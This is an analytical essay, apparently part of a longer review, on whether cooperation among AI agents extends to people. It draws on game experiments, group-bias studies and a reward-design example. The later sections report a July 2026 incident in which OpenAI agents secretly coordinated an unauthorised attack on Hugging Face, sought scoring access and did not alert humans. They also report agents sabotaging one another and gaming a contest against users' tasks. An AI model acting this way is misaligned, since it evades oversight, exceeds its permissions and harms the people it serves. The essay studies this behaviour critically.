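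However, the Advantage Alignment agents cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma with a partner who always cooperates, which counts against the argument. An agent that cared only about points would have cheated this partner, who never retaliates. Tit-for-tat responds to what a partner has done, not to what the partner could do in return, so a person who cooperates is safe with it even if they are powerless. It offers less protection to a person who has nothing to give, or whose honest mistake looks like a defection.

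None of these partners was human, and the models were small. But the results make it harder to rely on habits learned from human text, because ordinary training removed those habits in every model family the researchers tried. Similarly, agents in Jha and colleagues' study stopped sharing their numbers when they were rewarded separately.

### Models that reason before they choose

Training on games isn't the only thing that can weaken cooperation. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, compared models that answer directly with models that first write out their reasoning. In their prisoner's dilemma, each player has 100 points and can keep them or give them to the partner, who then receives double. The number of times each model gave its points away, out of 100 trials, was

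| Model family | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-4o and o1) | 95 | 16 |
| Google (Gemini 2.0 Flash) | 96 | 3 |
| DeepSeek (V3 and R1) | 3 | 0 |
| Anthropic (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 100 | 96 |

Because GPT-4o and o1 differ in more than their reasoning, Li and Shirado also had GPT-4o reason step by step. In a game where four players decide whether to contribute to a common fund, it contributed 96% of the time when it answered directly and 33% after fifteen steps of reasoning. Asking it to reflect on its first answer and respond again had a similar effect.

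The researchers conclude that reasoning can work against social intelligence. A more charitable reading is that the models solved the problem they were given, since the instructions described one round and said that any future interaction was uncertain. The payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma give a threshold of δ = 0.5 for sustaining cooperation in repeated play, and a player who has no reason to expect a second round should keep the points. If so, the reasoning models were not hostile, but they lacked the unconditional disposition to cooperate that would protect a person they expected to meet only once.

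That reading is less convincing for groups that played ten rounds. The models were not told how many rounds to expect, but from the second round onwards they could see that the game was continuing. Four copies of GPT-4o earned 3,932 points on average, and four copies of o1 earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than its GPT-4o partners by letting them contribute, and GPT-4o gradually contributed less. In groups with two copies of each model, cooperation fell below 50%.

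In another of the study's games, the model sees one participant take points from another, who can't respond, and can give up a few of its own points to punish the taker. Other agents might retaliate in this way for people who can't do so themselves. GPT-4o punished the taker 98% of the time and o1, a reasoning model, 59% of the time. DeepSeek's reasoning model always punished the taker, so reasoning doesn't consistently reduce this kind of protection.

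These models date from 2024 and early 2025. Claude hardly changed, and DeepSeek-V3 defected from the start. The differences between companies are as large as the effect of reasoning, so how developers train a model apparently matters at least as much as whether it reasons. The study involved no human players, and the instructions referred only to "participants".

### People who exploit cooperative machines

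Reciprocity also depends on how people treat the agent. Karpus and colleagues studied why people often cooperate less with machines than with other humans. People may not trust machines to cooperate, or they may expect machines to cooperate and take advantage of them.

A trust game can test whether distrust explains why people defect against AI agents. The first player can end the game with 30 points each or let the second player choose between 70 points each and 100 for themselves with nothing for the first player. The second player chooses only after the first has cooperated, so distrust can't be the reason for defecting. Among second players, 75% chose the equal split when the first player was human, compared with 34% when it was an AI agent.

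Other games gave smaller differences in the same direction:

| Game | Cooperated with a human | Cooperated with an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Trust game, second player | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 49% | 36% |
| Chicken | 69% | 56% |
| Stag Hunt | 86% | 80% (not significantly different) |

In each game, people predicted about as much cooperation from AI agents as from humans. Stag Hunt helps to rule out another explanation for why people exploited AI agents, that they wanted to beat the machine. In that game, a player who defects against a cooperative partner scores more than the partner but less than they would have by cooperating, and most people didn't defect. People exploited AI agents when they gained from it, and they reported feeling guilty about exploiting humans but not machines.

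*Exploiting the machine* (Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2025) reports a laboratory experiment in which people played the prisoner's dilemma with a human or an artificial agent. In single games, they cooperated equally often with both. In games with a known number of rounds, they cooperated less with the agent and were more likely to defect while expecting it to cooperate. They did so even though the agent was acting on behalf of a human.

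People's willingness to reciprocate with a machine seems to depend partly on whether a human benefits. *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines* (von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis, 2023) reports an online experiment with 1,198 people, in which participants reciprocated considerably more when they knew that a person would receive the machine's payoffs. That seems reasonable, since taking points from a program that has no use for them harms nobody. How people treat such a program may therefore reveal nothing about how they would treat an agent that represents another person.

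People often exploit machines, but not universally. *The art of compensation* describes a review of more than 90 experiments with computer players, which concluded that people behave more selfishly when some of the other players are artificial. In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, however, participants in the United States cooperated less with artificial agents than with humans, while those in Japan treated both about equally. Communication helps people and machines cooperate. In *When communicative AIs are cooperative actors* (2022), about 60% to 80% of people cooperated with a partner that proposed cooperation and kept its word, whether the partner was an AI or a human. *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) also reports high cooperation among 126 people who could chat with GPT-5.2 during repeated prisoner's dilemmas.

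*LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* may report the most useful result for designers. In an experiment with 1,152 people, the researchers gave language-model agents one of three characters, selfish, cooperative or fair, and let them talk with people before playing. Only the fair agents got people to cooperate as often as they did with other humans. The fair agents sometimes broke their promises, as people do, but they still established cooperation as the norm. The cooperative agents fell short of that level, which suggests that an agent's unconditional kindness may not be enough to win people's cooperation.

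### What an agent would learn from such partners

Suppose developers train an agent with people and reward it for its own points. Some of these people are reciprocators, who cooperate until the agent cheats them and then stop for good. The rest always defect. The agent can play tit-for-tat or always defect. With δ = 0.6, its expected points are

| Share of reciprocators | Tit-for-tat | Always defecting |
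|---|---|---|
| 75% | 6.00 | 5.50 |
| 34% | 3.54 | 3.86 |

The shares come from the trust game, a different game, so the numbers are only an illustration. The agent would learn to cooperate with people if they treated it as they treat one another, but it would learn to defect if they treated it as they treated the AI agents in the experiment. If the agent also trained with AI partners that reciprocate, and could tell them from people, it could learn a discriminating policy from experience alone.

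Longer relationships make this much less likely. At δ = 0.9, tit-for-tat earns more as long as at least one person in 17 reciprocates, because a good partnership is then worth far more than the single round lost to each exploiter. Remembering individuals also helps, because the agent can avoid holding one person's behaviour against the next. An agent that starts every conversation with no memory of the person can rely only on what it has learned about people in general.

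People may also respond to what they think the agent is doing. Blonski, Eibelshäuser and colleagues (2024) had people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas with learning algorithms, some that imitated humans and others that maximised their own profit. A theoretical threshold for cooperation predicted people's behaviour better when the algorithm maximised profit. People may thus become more calculating when their partner is, and an agent that learns from them would then gain even less from being generous.

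An agent can also mistake inconsistency for exploitation. In another of the games that Piche and colleagues used, Advantage Alignment agents learned a strategy close to permanent retaliation, in which one defection could end cooperation for good. A person who means to cooperate but defects by mistake in 5% of rounds would have about a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of getting through 20 rounds without triggering retaliation. Two copies that never make this mistake would cooperate throughout, so training among copies gives agents little incentive to learn forgiveness, which people often need. The participants who abandoned cooperation with S# would have fared badly with a partner like this.

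A forgiving agent still has the harder problem of distinguishing a person who won't return a favour from one who can't, since it gets nothing back from either. If it cooperates with everyone, it helps people who can't reciprocate but lets others exploit it, which harms the party it represents. Cooperating only with those who reciprocate protects that party but denies help to people who can't return it.

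The prisoner's dilemma usually overstates the conflict between cooperating and resisting exploitation, because a player in that game can resist only by defecting. An agent that negotiates for someone can turn down a bad offer, ask for a written commitment or call in its principal without deceiving the other person. It could also make further favours depend on how people treat it while staying honest with everyone, including people who would never discover a lie.

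## Whether language models treat human and AI partners differently

An agent may cooperate with its copies but cheat people because people are less likely to notice cheating and to retaliate. It may also treat a partner differently just because the partner is human. To separate these two causes, researchers keep the partner's behaviour fixed and change only what they tell the model about who the partner is. The partner is usually a script, so most of this evidence shows how models treat partners labelled as human rather than actual people.

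### The label-swap test

Suppose a model starts with $10 and can entrust any part of it to a partner who has returned half of what earlier players sent. When the prompt describes the partner as an AI agent, the model sends $8. When it describes the same partner as a person, the model sends $5. The two prompts are otherwise identical, so the label must have caused the difference. For a given record of past behaviour, the label gap is

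G = average cooperation with a partner labelled AI − average cooperation with the same partner labelled human

An inclusive policy has a G close to zero, and a discriminating policy has a large positive one.

A prompt that doesn't say whether the partner is a human or an AI helps to show whether the model favours AI partners or penalises people. If the model sends this partner $5, the same amount it sends a human, that suggests it favours AI partners. The result isn't conclusive, because the model may assume that an unlabelled partner is human.

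Labelling a partner as human or AI also gives the model information about how the partner may behave. The model might predict that people will be worse at arithmetic or slower to return money, and act on that prediction without favouring either group. Researchers can partly check this by separately asking the model to predict what the partner will do.

It is harder to infer a lasting disposition from G, because the gap might disappear with different wording, a longer relationship or more time to reason. A G of zero isn't conclusive either, since the model may treat people well only when the prompt says they are people, which prompts in real work may not do.

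Research from 2026 on models that protect other models needs the same comparison between AI and human partners. The agents involved in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face also helped their peers. A model that covers for another model might do as much for a human colleague, so it discriminates only if it would do less for a person in the same position.

### Dividing points between two groups

In social psychology experiments, people asked to divide points between two groups tend to favour their own, even if the groups are meaningless. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, gave this task to 64 agents, all running on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. In each trial, an agent chose one of 13 ways to give points to two others and received nothing itself. In one version, option 1 gave 18 points to a member of the agent's own group and 6 to an outsider, option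 7 gave each 12, and higher options favoured the outsider. In the other two versions, each extra point for the agent's own side reduced the outsider's share by about two points in one and about half a point in the other.

When both recipients came from the same group, the average choice was always close to the middle, between 6.5 and 7.4. With one recipient from each group, the averages were

| Other group | Outsider loses 2 per point gained | Outsider loses 1 | Outsider loses ½ |
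|---|---|---|---|
| More agents | 4.67 | 4.17 | 2.84 |
| Described as human | 6.73 | 6.72 | 6.95 |
| Described as human, doubt planted in the agents' profiles | 6.53 | 6.38 | 6.16 |
| Described as human, doubt planted in the agents' memories | 6.34 | 3.05 | 2.82 |

The agents favoured their own group over another group of agents, but not over people. The favouritism returned when the researchers planted text suggesting that no real people were taking part. Planting this doubt in the profiles had a small effect that faded over the trials, while planting it in the agents' memories had a larger, longer-lasting effect. The p-values reported for the smallest shifts look too low for their standard errors, unless the researchers compared each agent's choices with the same agent's choices in other conditions. A filter that removed unverified claims about identity before the agents stored them brought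 the averages back to between 6.7 and 7.0.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the model has a general bias towards its own group and a separate norm of fairness to humans, which applies only when it believes that a human is present. The results fit this conclusion, but the experiment didn't simply swap the label "AI" for "human". The agents' profiles described them as pupils at a boarding school, and the standard prompts never mentioned AI. One agent's stated reason for an extreme choice was to reward a classmate. The first row therefore shows a bias between two groups of imaginary pupils, not a preference for AI over people. In the only condition where the agents read that the others were human and had no reason to doubt it, they treated people as fairly as anyone else.

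The planted doubt also changes what a fair choice would be, because no person loses any points if the "humans" are only characters in a simulation. The danger is that an agent might wrongly conclude that a real person is simulated, and agents often can't verify who is on the other side. Wang and colleagues always planted the doubt themselves, so their results don't show how often agents would develop it unprompted.

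### Following a wrong majority

In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) used a cleaner test to measure a different outcome: whose answers a model accepts. They first gave a model a multiple-choice question on its own. If it answered correctly, they asked again in a fresh conversation that showed seven other participants all choosing the same wrong option. A model conforms if it switches to that option.

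The researchers tested 12 open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families on nine tasks. With unlabelled participants, the models conformed in 13.3% of trials. In the labelled conditions, one sentence told the model which group it belonged to, and each answer carried a group label:

| Groups | Majority from the model's own group | Majority from the other group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
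| Blue and Green (arbitrary) | 16.4% | 4.2% | 12.2 points |
| Own model family and GPT | 16.4% | 6.9% | 9.5 points |
| AI and human | 17.4% | 11.8% | 5.6 points |

The rise from 13.3% to 17.4% with an AI majority is statistically significant (p = 0.0075), but the fall to 11.8% with a human majority is not (p = 0.30). The models apparently gave extra weight to AI participants without discounting people. Of the three pairs of labels, AI and human produced the smallest overall difference, less than half that of two meaningless colours. Soffer and colleagues suggest that training models to take human input seriously may protect people from the usual discount. They add that the models may have assumed the unlabelled participants were human, in which case labelling them as human would change little.

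Replacing one of the seven participants with one who gave the correct answer did not reliably reduce conformity. When six AI participants were wrong and one human was right, the models conformed in 20.0% of trials, more than when all seven AI participants were wrong. Conformity also rose with the other pairs of labels, so the effect isn't specific to humans. It would still matter when a human reviewer objects to a change that several AI reviewers have approved and another agent decides whose comments to follow.

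These effects largely disappeared when the models explained their reasoning before answering. Conformity then fell to 6.7% with unlabelled participants, 8.1% with an AI majority and 7.4% with a human one, and neither label made a significant difference. Conformity also no longer rose noticeably when a correct human faced an AI majority. The models had between 3 and 72 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training) and are older than today's leading models, so the results mostly concern small models that answer immediately. Soffer and colleagues point out that developers may still choose such models to save money.

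Other experiments on whom models believe suggest the opposite. In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) showed four models earlier answers attributed to friends, human experts or other language models. The models followed the human experts significantly more than the other language models, even when the experts were wrong. However, the other language models were not described as experts, and models might follow anyone with that title. A fair test would compare human experts with AI experts.

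A model's stated trust may also differ from its choices. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026) found that models rated human experts as more trustworthy than algorithms, but more often chose to rely on the algorithm when both had performed equally well. This preference was weakest in predicting heart disease, where they chose the algorithm 52.8% of the time and the human 34.6%. The models included GPT-3.5 and early versions of Llama 3 and Claude 3. The study is only indirect evidence about teammates, because an algorithm that makes predictions is not quite a fellow agent.

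### When generosity has a cost

In the task that Wang and colleagues used, an agent could favour its group without giving anything up. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, 2026) examined how much of the usual favouritism depends on this. The study tested 15 OpenAI models and three Claude models in societies, usually of eight agents, that were divided into two groups with arbitrary names. Neither group was labelled "human" or "AI", so the study provides evidence about the cause of group bias rather than about G itself.

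Chen measured favouritism as the points an agent gives to a member of its own group minus the points it gives to an outsider. In the first version of the task, the agent divides ten points between the two. In the second, it can also keep points for itself. Among the 12 models that showed a large bias in the first version, the effect of a group name alone fell from a median of about 6 points to about 2 when the agent could keep points. For GPT-4o mini, the model in the boarding-school experiment, it fell from 2.7 to 1.5.

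A group name mattered much more once agents had a history. After ten rounds of watching members of each group favour one another, most models strongly favoured their own group, even when giving left them with less. They also favoured strangers who shared only the group's name. To find out what the agents had learned, Chen replaced the real history with scripts. In one script each group favoured itself, in another everyone shared equally, and in a third the agent's own group favoured the outsiders. In a fourth, individual behaviour conflicted with group membership, because an insider had been stingy to the agent and an outsider had been generous.

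| Average favouritism, costly version | GPT-4o mini | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group name alone | 1.5 | 2.3 | 0.0 | −0.1 |
| Each group favours itself | 5.7 | 9.0 | 5.6 | 0.8 |
| Everyone shares equally | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Own group favours outsiders | −5.6 | −9.0 | −6.7 | −3.2 |
| Stingy insider, generous outsider | 2.1 | −8.9 | −7.5 | −4.0 |

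The fourth row is negative, which would not happen if the models had a fixed loyalty to their group. Chen concludes that the models conform to what they have seen their group do. GPT-6 Astra looked impartial in real games because it opened them by sharing equally, so it saw only equal sharing. When Chen showed it a history of favouritism, it copied that too. Claude Opus 5.5 readily copied generosity to outsiders but hardly copied favouritism towards its own group, so conformity doesn't fully explain every model's behaviour.

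If the same mechanism applied to people and AI agents, how an agent treated a person would depend heavily on what it had seen its teammates do. It might leave out a human newcomer if it had watched other agents pass information only to one another, but help the newcomer if it had watched them help people. The last row of the table is encouraging for people who work with stronger models, because those models returned an individual's generosity despite the group's habits. A newcomer has no record yet, however, and in another of Chen's tests, most of the stronger models gave about 9 points to an established member and 1 to someone who had just joined.

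Applying these results to human partners is an inference, and the label "human" may itself trigger a norm of fairness, as it did in Wang and colleagues' study. The size of the effects also depended on how the prompt was worded. One plainer wording removed the effect of history in several small and mid-sized models, though the stronger OpenAI models showed it under all four wordings.

### AI-written text and human authorship

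A model can treat people and AI systems differently without being told which is which, because their writing differs. In *AI-AI Bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) had five language models choose between two descriptions of the same product, research paper or film, one written by a person and the other by a language model. They showed each pair in both orders, since some models tend to pick whichever text comes first.

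All five models preferred GPT-4's product descriptions to human-written ones, choosing them between 77% and 95% of the time. Human judges chose GPT-4's descriptions only 36% of the time, so better writing does not obviously explain the models' preference. Laurito and colleagues warn that models which make economic decisions could discriminate against people in general. A person's proposal might lose to an equally good one from an AI agent because of how it is written, even if neither names its author.

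A later analysis of the same data, *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026), suggests that the models don't specifically favour their own writing. It separates three influences: how appealing each model's text was to every judge, how much each judge liked AI text in general, and whether a judge gave its own text an extra advantage. The estimated extra advantage was 1.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6. The data would very probably have revealed an advantage of five points, but could have missed one of two or three. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands and discloses that the question affects its business, but others can check the analysis because it uses public data.

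A shared taste may be worse for mixed teams than self-preference. If each model preferred only its own style, a person working with models from several companies would be one outsider among many. With a shared taste, all the models might favour one another's drafts over the person's. The five models date from 2023 and 2024, so newer ones may have different tastes.

Language models can favour a text when they are told a human wrote it. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), 13 AI models and a group of human judges evaluated passages in a literary style, with the author labels sometimes reversed. The human judges chose the AI text 13.7 percentage points more often when it was labelled as human than when it was labelled correctly, and the AI models chose it 34.3 points more often. Even the neutral labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored" produced a similar bias.

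These findings are compatible because one concerns style and the other concerns the authorship label. A person's text may be at a disadvantage when its author is unknown but gain an advantage when the reader learns that a human wrote it. The net effect in a real team is hard to predict, particularly because human authorship may carry unusual prestige in literature, and a human label might help a bug report much less.

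### Possible causes

A preference for familiar style can explain why models choose AI-written descriptions, but it can't explain all of the differences in how they treat human and AI partners. In the experiment by Soffer and colleagues, participants answered with a single letter, which was the same whether it was labeled AI or human, so there was no style to prefer.

Role-play explains more, because a prompt that divides characters into Group A and Group B and offers nothing else to consider encourages a model to take sides. In one of Chen's checks, deleting the sentence telling agents that they would receive nothing either way cut the share of all-or-nothing choices from over half to a quarter. Letting agents keep points cut it to zero. The instruction used by Soffer and colleagues also described the AI participants as "like you", which may have encouraged the model to side with them. Role-play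 explains that experiment less fully, since the models had already found the correct answers to the questions. Even if a bias begins as role-play, a deployed agent could act on it whenever its instructions describe a team of AI agents and a human outsider.

Human writing is full of people who trust their own group and doubt others, so models could have learned this pattern before any training in teams. The results with arbitrary colours support this explanation, because the models can't have had a stake in Group Blue. But the models may not have learned a fixed loyalty from human text. Chen's results fit a more flexible habit of copying the group, and models could also have learned the norm of fairness towards people that Wang and colleagues observed from the same text.

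A more direct experiment shows that training documents can change how a model treats people. Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, trained copies of the open model Qwen3-32B on invented documents about people who use AI assistants. The sets of documents had the same tasks and settings, but in one set most users wanted to help others, and in another most wanted to exploit them. The copies then played a trust game in which they could send up to $10 to a partner, who received three times the amount sent and could return some of it.

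After seeing a record of ten generous exchanges, the copy that had read about exploitative users sent $7.3 to a person but only $3.7 to a regular user of AI assistants. The copy that had read about helpful users sent about $8.6 to each. Both copies expected an AI-assistant user to return about $15 in exchange for the full $10, so pessimism about returns doesn't explain the difference. After a record of ten exploitative exchanges, the first copy sent a person $0.08 on average, but it sent $7.19 when a random device with the same record decided how much to return. The pattern was weaker in a second model, OLMo, which sent $1.5 when a person decided and $3.5 when the device did.

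The two copies differed more in what they sent to unfamiliar people than in what they sent to unfamiliar AI agents, so the training documents about users had changed how they treated people relative to AI. This is better evidence of a lasting disposition than a response to a label in a prompt, because the distrust came from training and carried over to games that the documents did not describe. The models' stated beliefs about users shifted even when documents about exploitative users made up only 1% of the training text. Reports on the misuse of AI could influence future models in a similar way, even with no AI team involved.

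None of these studies isolates the effect of training with AI partners, the possible cause that matters most here. There is no public information on whether most of the models were ever trained in AI teams. Soffer and colleagues note that companies publish rules about which agents a model should obey, but say little about how much weight it should give another agent's opinion. They suggest, but did not test, that rewarding agents for collaboration could strengthen their preference for AI peers.

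GPT-5.6 is a partial exception because OpenAI trained it for multi-agent orchestration, but that alone doesn't show which partners or rewards the training used. In Chen's costly version, a group name alone was worth 1.9 to 2.3 points to the three GPT-5.6 models, compared with 4.4 for the older GPT-5.4. This comparison gives no sign that orchestration training increases group bias, but the models differ in many other ways and the labels were arbitrary. A direct test would train one copy of a model in AI teams and another for just as long on solo tasks, then measure G for both.

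## What training in AI teams has taught language-model agents

Until someone runs that test, the best evidence is the rewards that developers give to teams of agents, which show what training encourages, and the behaviour of models that have practised working together. Companies rarely publish the rewards they use for language models, and the clearest published example comes from a video game.

### Team spirit in OpenAI Five

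OpenAI Five, the Dota 2 program, consisted of five agents, one for each hero on its team. Each agent earned points for events such as destroying an enemy tower. OpenAI then mixed these points with the team's average:

reward = (1 − τ) × own points + τ × team average

The number τ, which OpenAI called team spirit, runs from 0 to 1. At 0, each agent plays for itself, and at 1, all five receive the same reward, so they play a common-payoff game among themselves.

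Under this formula, an agent can earn more by giving something up. Suppose five agents each have a task worth 1 point. One of them can give up a 0.10 chance of success to raise the chances of each of the other four by 0.05. The others gain 0.20 between them, so the team's expected total rises by 0.10 and its average by 0.02. The agent's own reward changes by

(1 − τ) × (−0.10) + τ × 0.02 = −0.10 + 0.12τ

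This is positive once τ exceeds about 0.83. Below that, training discourages the sacrifice even though the team would be better off. More generally, if a sacrifice costs the agent c and gives each of its n − 1 teammates b, it pays when

τ > nc / ((n − 1)(b + c))

An agent needs much less team spirit to make a very small sacrifice. If it gives up 0.01 instead of 0.10, the threshold falls from 0.83 to about 0.21.

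OpenAI started training with τ at 0.2 and raised it later. *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (2025) explains that the low starting value gave the agents a less noisy signal while they learned basic skills. With a fully shared reward, the effect of one agent's action shrinks to a fifth, because the formula averages that agent's result with those of its four teammates. If the five results are independent and equally noisy, the noise shrinks only to about 45% (1/√5), so an agent would need about five times as many games to find out whether its action had helped.

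This sum leaves out harm to people outside the team. Suppose the sacrifice in the example also lowered such a person's score by 0.50 points. The agents and the person together would be 0.40 points worse off, but the agents' rewards would be the same, and with τ at 1 training would still reinforce the sacrifice. Raising τ makes agents more generous to their teammates but no more careful with other people, unless developers add those people's results to the reward.

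A reward can also take outsiders' results into account without giving agents a reason to help them. OpenAI Five's reward subtracted the opposing team's points, so its agents benefited when their opponents did worse. That suits a two-sided game, but it would be a poor model for an agent whose work affects customers or colleagues on another team.

OpenAI Five also shows that teamwork doesn't have to come from imitating people. OpenAI reported that the agents began with random behaviour and learned entirely from self-play, without recordings of human games. Language models can learn teamwork both from imitating people and from training together, which makes their behaviour harder to explain.

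### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model. Agents that should have worked separately began communicating, and about 700 of them joined in an unauthorised attack on Hugging Face. The incident is relevant to whether cooperation carries over to people because of how the agents treated one another and whom they left out.

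*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Two of the researchers are from METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, and one is from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The agents divided up the work, passed on their notes when their runs were about to end, and developed conventions such as HOLD and VETO to avoid interfering with one another. They also had conflicts. One agent allowed about 40 seconds for objections to a risky plan, then went ahead when nobody answered.

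The investigators found many of the messages hard to understand without a lot of context. But other agents often seemed to understand them at once, perhaps because they were copies of the same model, or similar models, working on similar tasks. The messages had a length limit, which explains some of the abbreviations. Still, this is an example from outside a game of agents communicating easily in a form that people struggle to read.

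OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) traces the collaboration to training. OpenAI trains its most advanced models to communicate through a collaboration tool that lets a model start a few helpers and delegate parts of a task to them. When it reviewed past training, OpenAI found rare cases of agents without the tool improvising other ways to communicate. In May, for example, an agent whose task depended on a missing file left a note asking other agents to upload it. OpenAI believes this behaviour began as a generalisation from training with the tool, and that further training then reinforced it. In one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed fairly constant, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they shouldn't have, became much more common.

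If OpenAI is right, cooperation learned in small teams working on one task carried over to a large group of agents with separate tasks. That is a considerable generalisation, but all the new partners were AI agents. OpenAI has also not published a comparison with a model trained without the tool. The research model trained when agents were already improvising ways to communicate, so it may have learned the habit directly rather than by generalising.

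### Agents that risked their own scores

Some agents ran experiments that could ruin their own chance of passing the test but might produce information useful to the others. Coordinating agents recruited volunteers for these experiments, often from agents with little time left, and sometimes pressed them to keep their promises. Several volunteers crashed or ended their own runs.

Many of the volunteers thought they were giving up less than it appears, because they wrongly believed they had already disqualified themselves. One that still had a very large budget hesitated, then reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." This corresponds to the sacrifice in the five-agent example in which the agent loses 0.01, which is worth making at a fairly low level of team spirit.

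Agents that still hoped to pass provide better evidence. One prepared an experiment whose result would be sent to the others after its own run had ended, although it noted that the result wouldn't help it. But the agent that first proposed this kind of experiment cancelled its attempt because it decided the risk to its own task was too great. The agents apparently considered what they had to lose, at least some of the time.

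The investigators also had an AI model tag the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for new participants. An agent could have several motives:

| Apparent motive for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scoring system, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to their task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
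| Exploring whatever might be useful | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

The bottom row covers only reasons for joining the attack, so it could leave out agents that helped their peers in other ways. Wijk and colleagues report that agents usually shared information freely, with no clear benefit to their own tasks.

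The agents rarely considered involving people. A search of about 1,300 transcripts found between three and six agents that thought about alerting a human, and none that alerted one. One decided that alerting someone wasn't its task. Others saw no obvious way to reach anyone and didn't look for one, and some reported their concerns to the other agents instead. One agent wanted to email a researcher for access to data. It first asked the group for permission, and dropped the idea when another agent objected that the researcher probably wouldn't want to be contacted. The agents still considered people's interests to some extent, but they asked one another to make a decision that belonged to a human.

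The investigators had six days at OpenAI and far more text than they could read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to search and summarise it. They caught it making mistakes, suspect that it described the agents too charitably, and cannot rule out that it misled them deliberately. They had no time to check the motives in the table carefully. The transcripts come only from agents that had found the group, out of tens of thousands that OpenAI had started, so the figures don't show how common such behaviour is among agents in general.

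### Why the agents helped one another

The investigation's agreed scope did not include how the behaviour arose in training, so several explanations remain open. One is that OpenAI rewarded agents partly for their team's results. The agents could then have learned to make sacrifices like the one in the five-agent example, and kept making them in a test that scored them separately. This would explain why agents gave away information they had no use for, and why the investigators noticed no free-riding. But OpenAI does not say in its account of the collaboration training how it divided the reward, only that working with other agents was beneficial.

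The training that OpenAI describes might also have taught helper agents the simpler habit of doing what a coordinating agent asks, without ever weighing their own results against the team's. A helper that carries out part of another agent's task may have no score of its own to give up. If the whole task succeeds, training reinforces what the helper did, which was mostly to follow instructions.

The incident partly supports this explanation. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, 9 had assignments that came directly or indirectly from a single coordinator. One volunteer reasoned, "We should obey collective." This fits well with Ngo's worry that agents might learn to obey a broad class of artificial agents. But nobody had told the first agents to run experiments for the others, and many agents chose their own work after reading what the group was doing. Some may simply have followed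 the majority, as Chen's models did. One agent recognised that the attack was outside its task but continued partly because its peers were taking part.

Self-interest is the simplest explanation for why agents joined the group. According to OpenAI, 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed. Agents facing the same obstacle would all benefit if one of them found a way around it. But self-interest can't explain why an agent risked its run for a result it would never see. Having little left to lose makes such a sacrifice smaller, but it doesn't give the agent a reason to make it. Agents could have been repaying earlier help, but explicit exchanges of favours made up only a very small part of their messages.

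Finally, the agents may have imitated human teamwork. Some described their choices in terms of fairness, altruism and duty to their peers, ideas they could have learned from human writing. These descriptions are weak evidence of imitation, because a language model would probably use such words whatever made it cooperate.

Self-interest probably accounts for most of the participation, since the search for information about the scoring appeared in nearly every transcript that the investigators tagged. The sacrifices need something more, and the evidence doesn't clearly favour group reward, instructions or imitation. The choice matters because each explanation leads to a different prediction about a person who joins such a group:

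| Main cause of the cooperation | Likely treatment of a person |
|---|---|
| Group reward | Help if the agents count the person as a teammate |
| Following instructions | Obedience, unless other agents' instructions take priority |
| Self-interest | Help if the person has something useful to offer |
| Imitation of human teamwork | Roughly the help that a human colleague would get |

No person took part in the agents' discussions, so the incident can't show which prediction is right, or whether the agents would have done less for a human than for one another. Researchers could recreate a harmless version of it and, in some runs, label the agent asking for help "human", as in the label-swap experiments. They could also vary whether the request comes with an instruction and whether helping would benefit the group.

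### When agents have incompatible tasks

In the July incident, the agents' goals were compatible, since a way to pass one task would often have worked for the others. Anthropic's experiments from August 2026 show that agents can behave differently when their goals conflict. In one, three copies of the same Claude model had to rewrite a program on a shared machine, each in a different programming language. None knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic ran this test 120 times with each model, for up to four hours at a time.

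Agents running on every model soon assumed that the other agents were obstructing them on purpose, and began to sabotage the others' work and lock them out of the machine. They fought even though they were copies of the same model. With two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs ended with one agent winning by force or with no settlement. With the newer Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, although in some of them one agent had taken control by force and later given it back. Greater capability therefore helped agents win fights quickly as well as making them more peaceful.

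Agents often reached a truce by working out that their rivals had conflicting instructions and weren't hostile. They apologised, removed the harmful code they had written and asked for a human to intervene. That looks much better than the July incident, but the agents on the shared machine had legitimate tasks that only a human could reconcile, while those in the July incident were trying to cheat and had a reason not to draw attention to it.

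An agreement between agents doesn't necessarily serve the people they work for. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents settled the dispute with a contest to see which programming language performed best, and the losers accepted the result. The agent working in Rust had looked for performance measures that would seem neutral but favour its own version. The other two gave up the tasks their users had set. An agent that put its user first would have reported the conflict and let the user decide whether to enter a contest.

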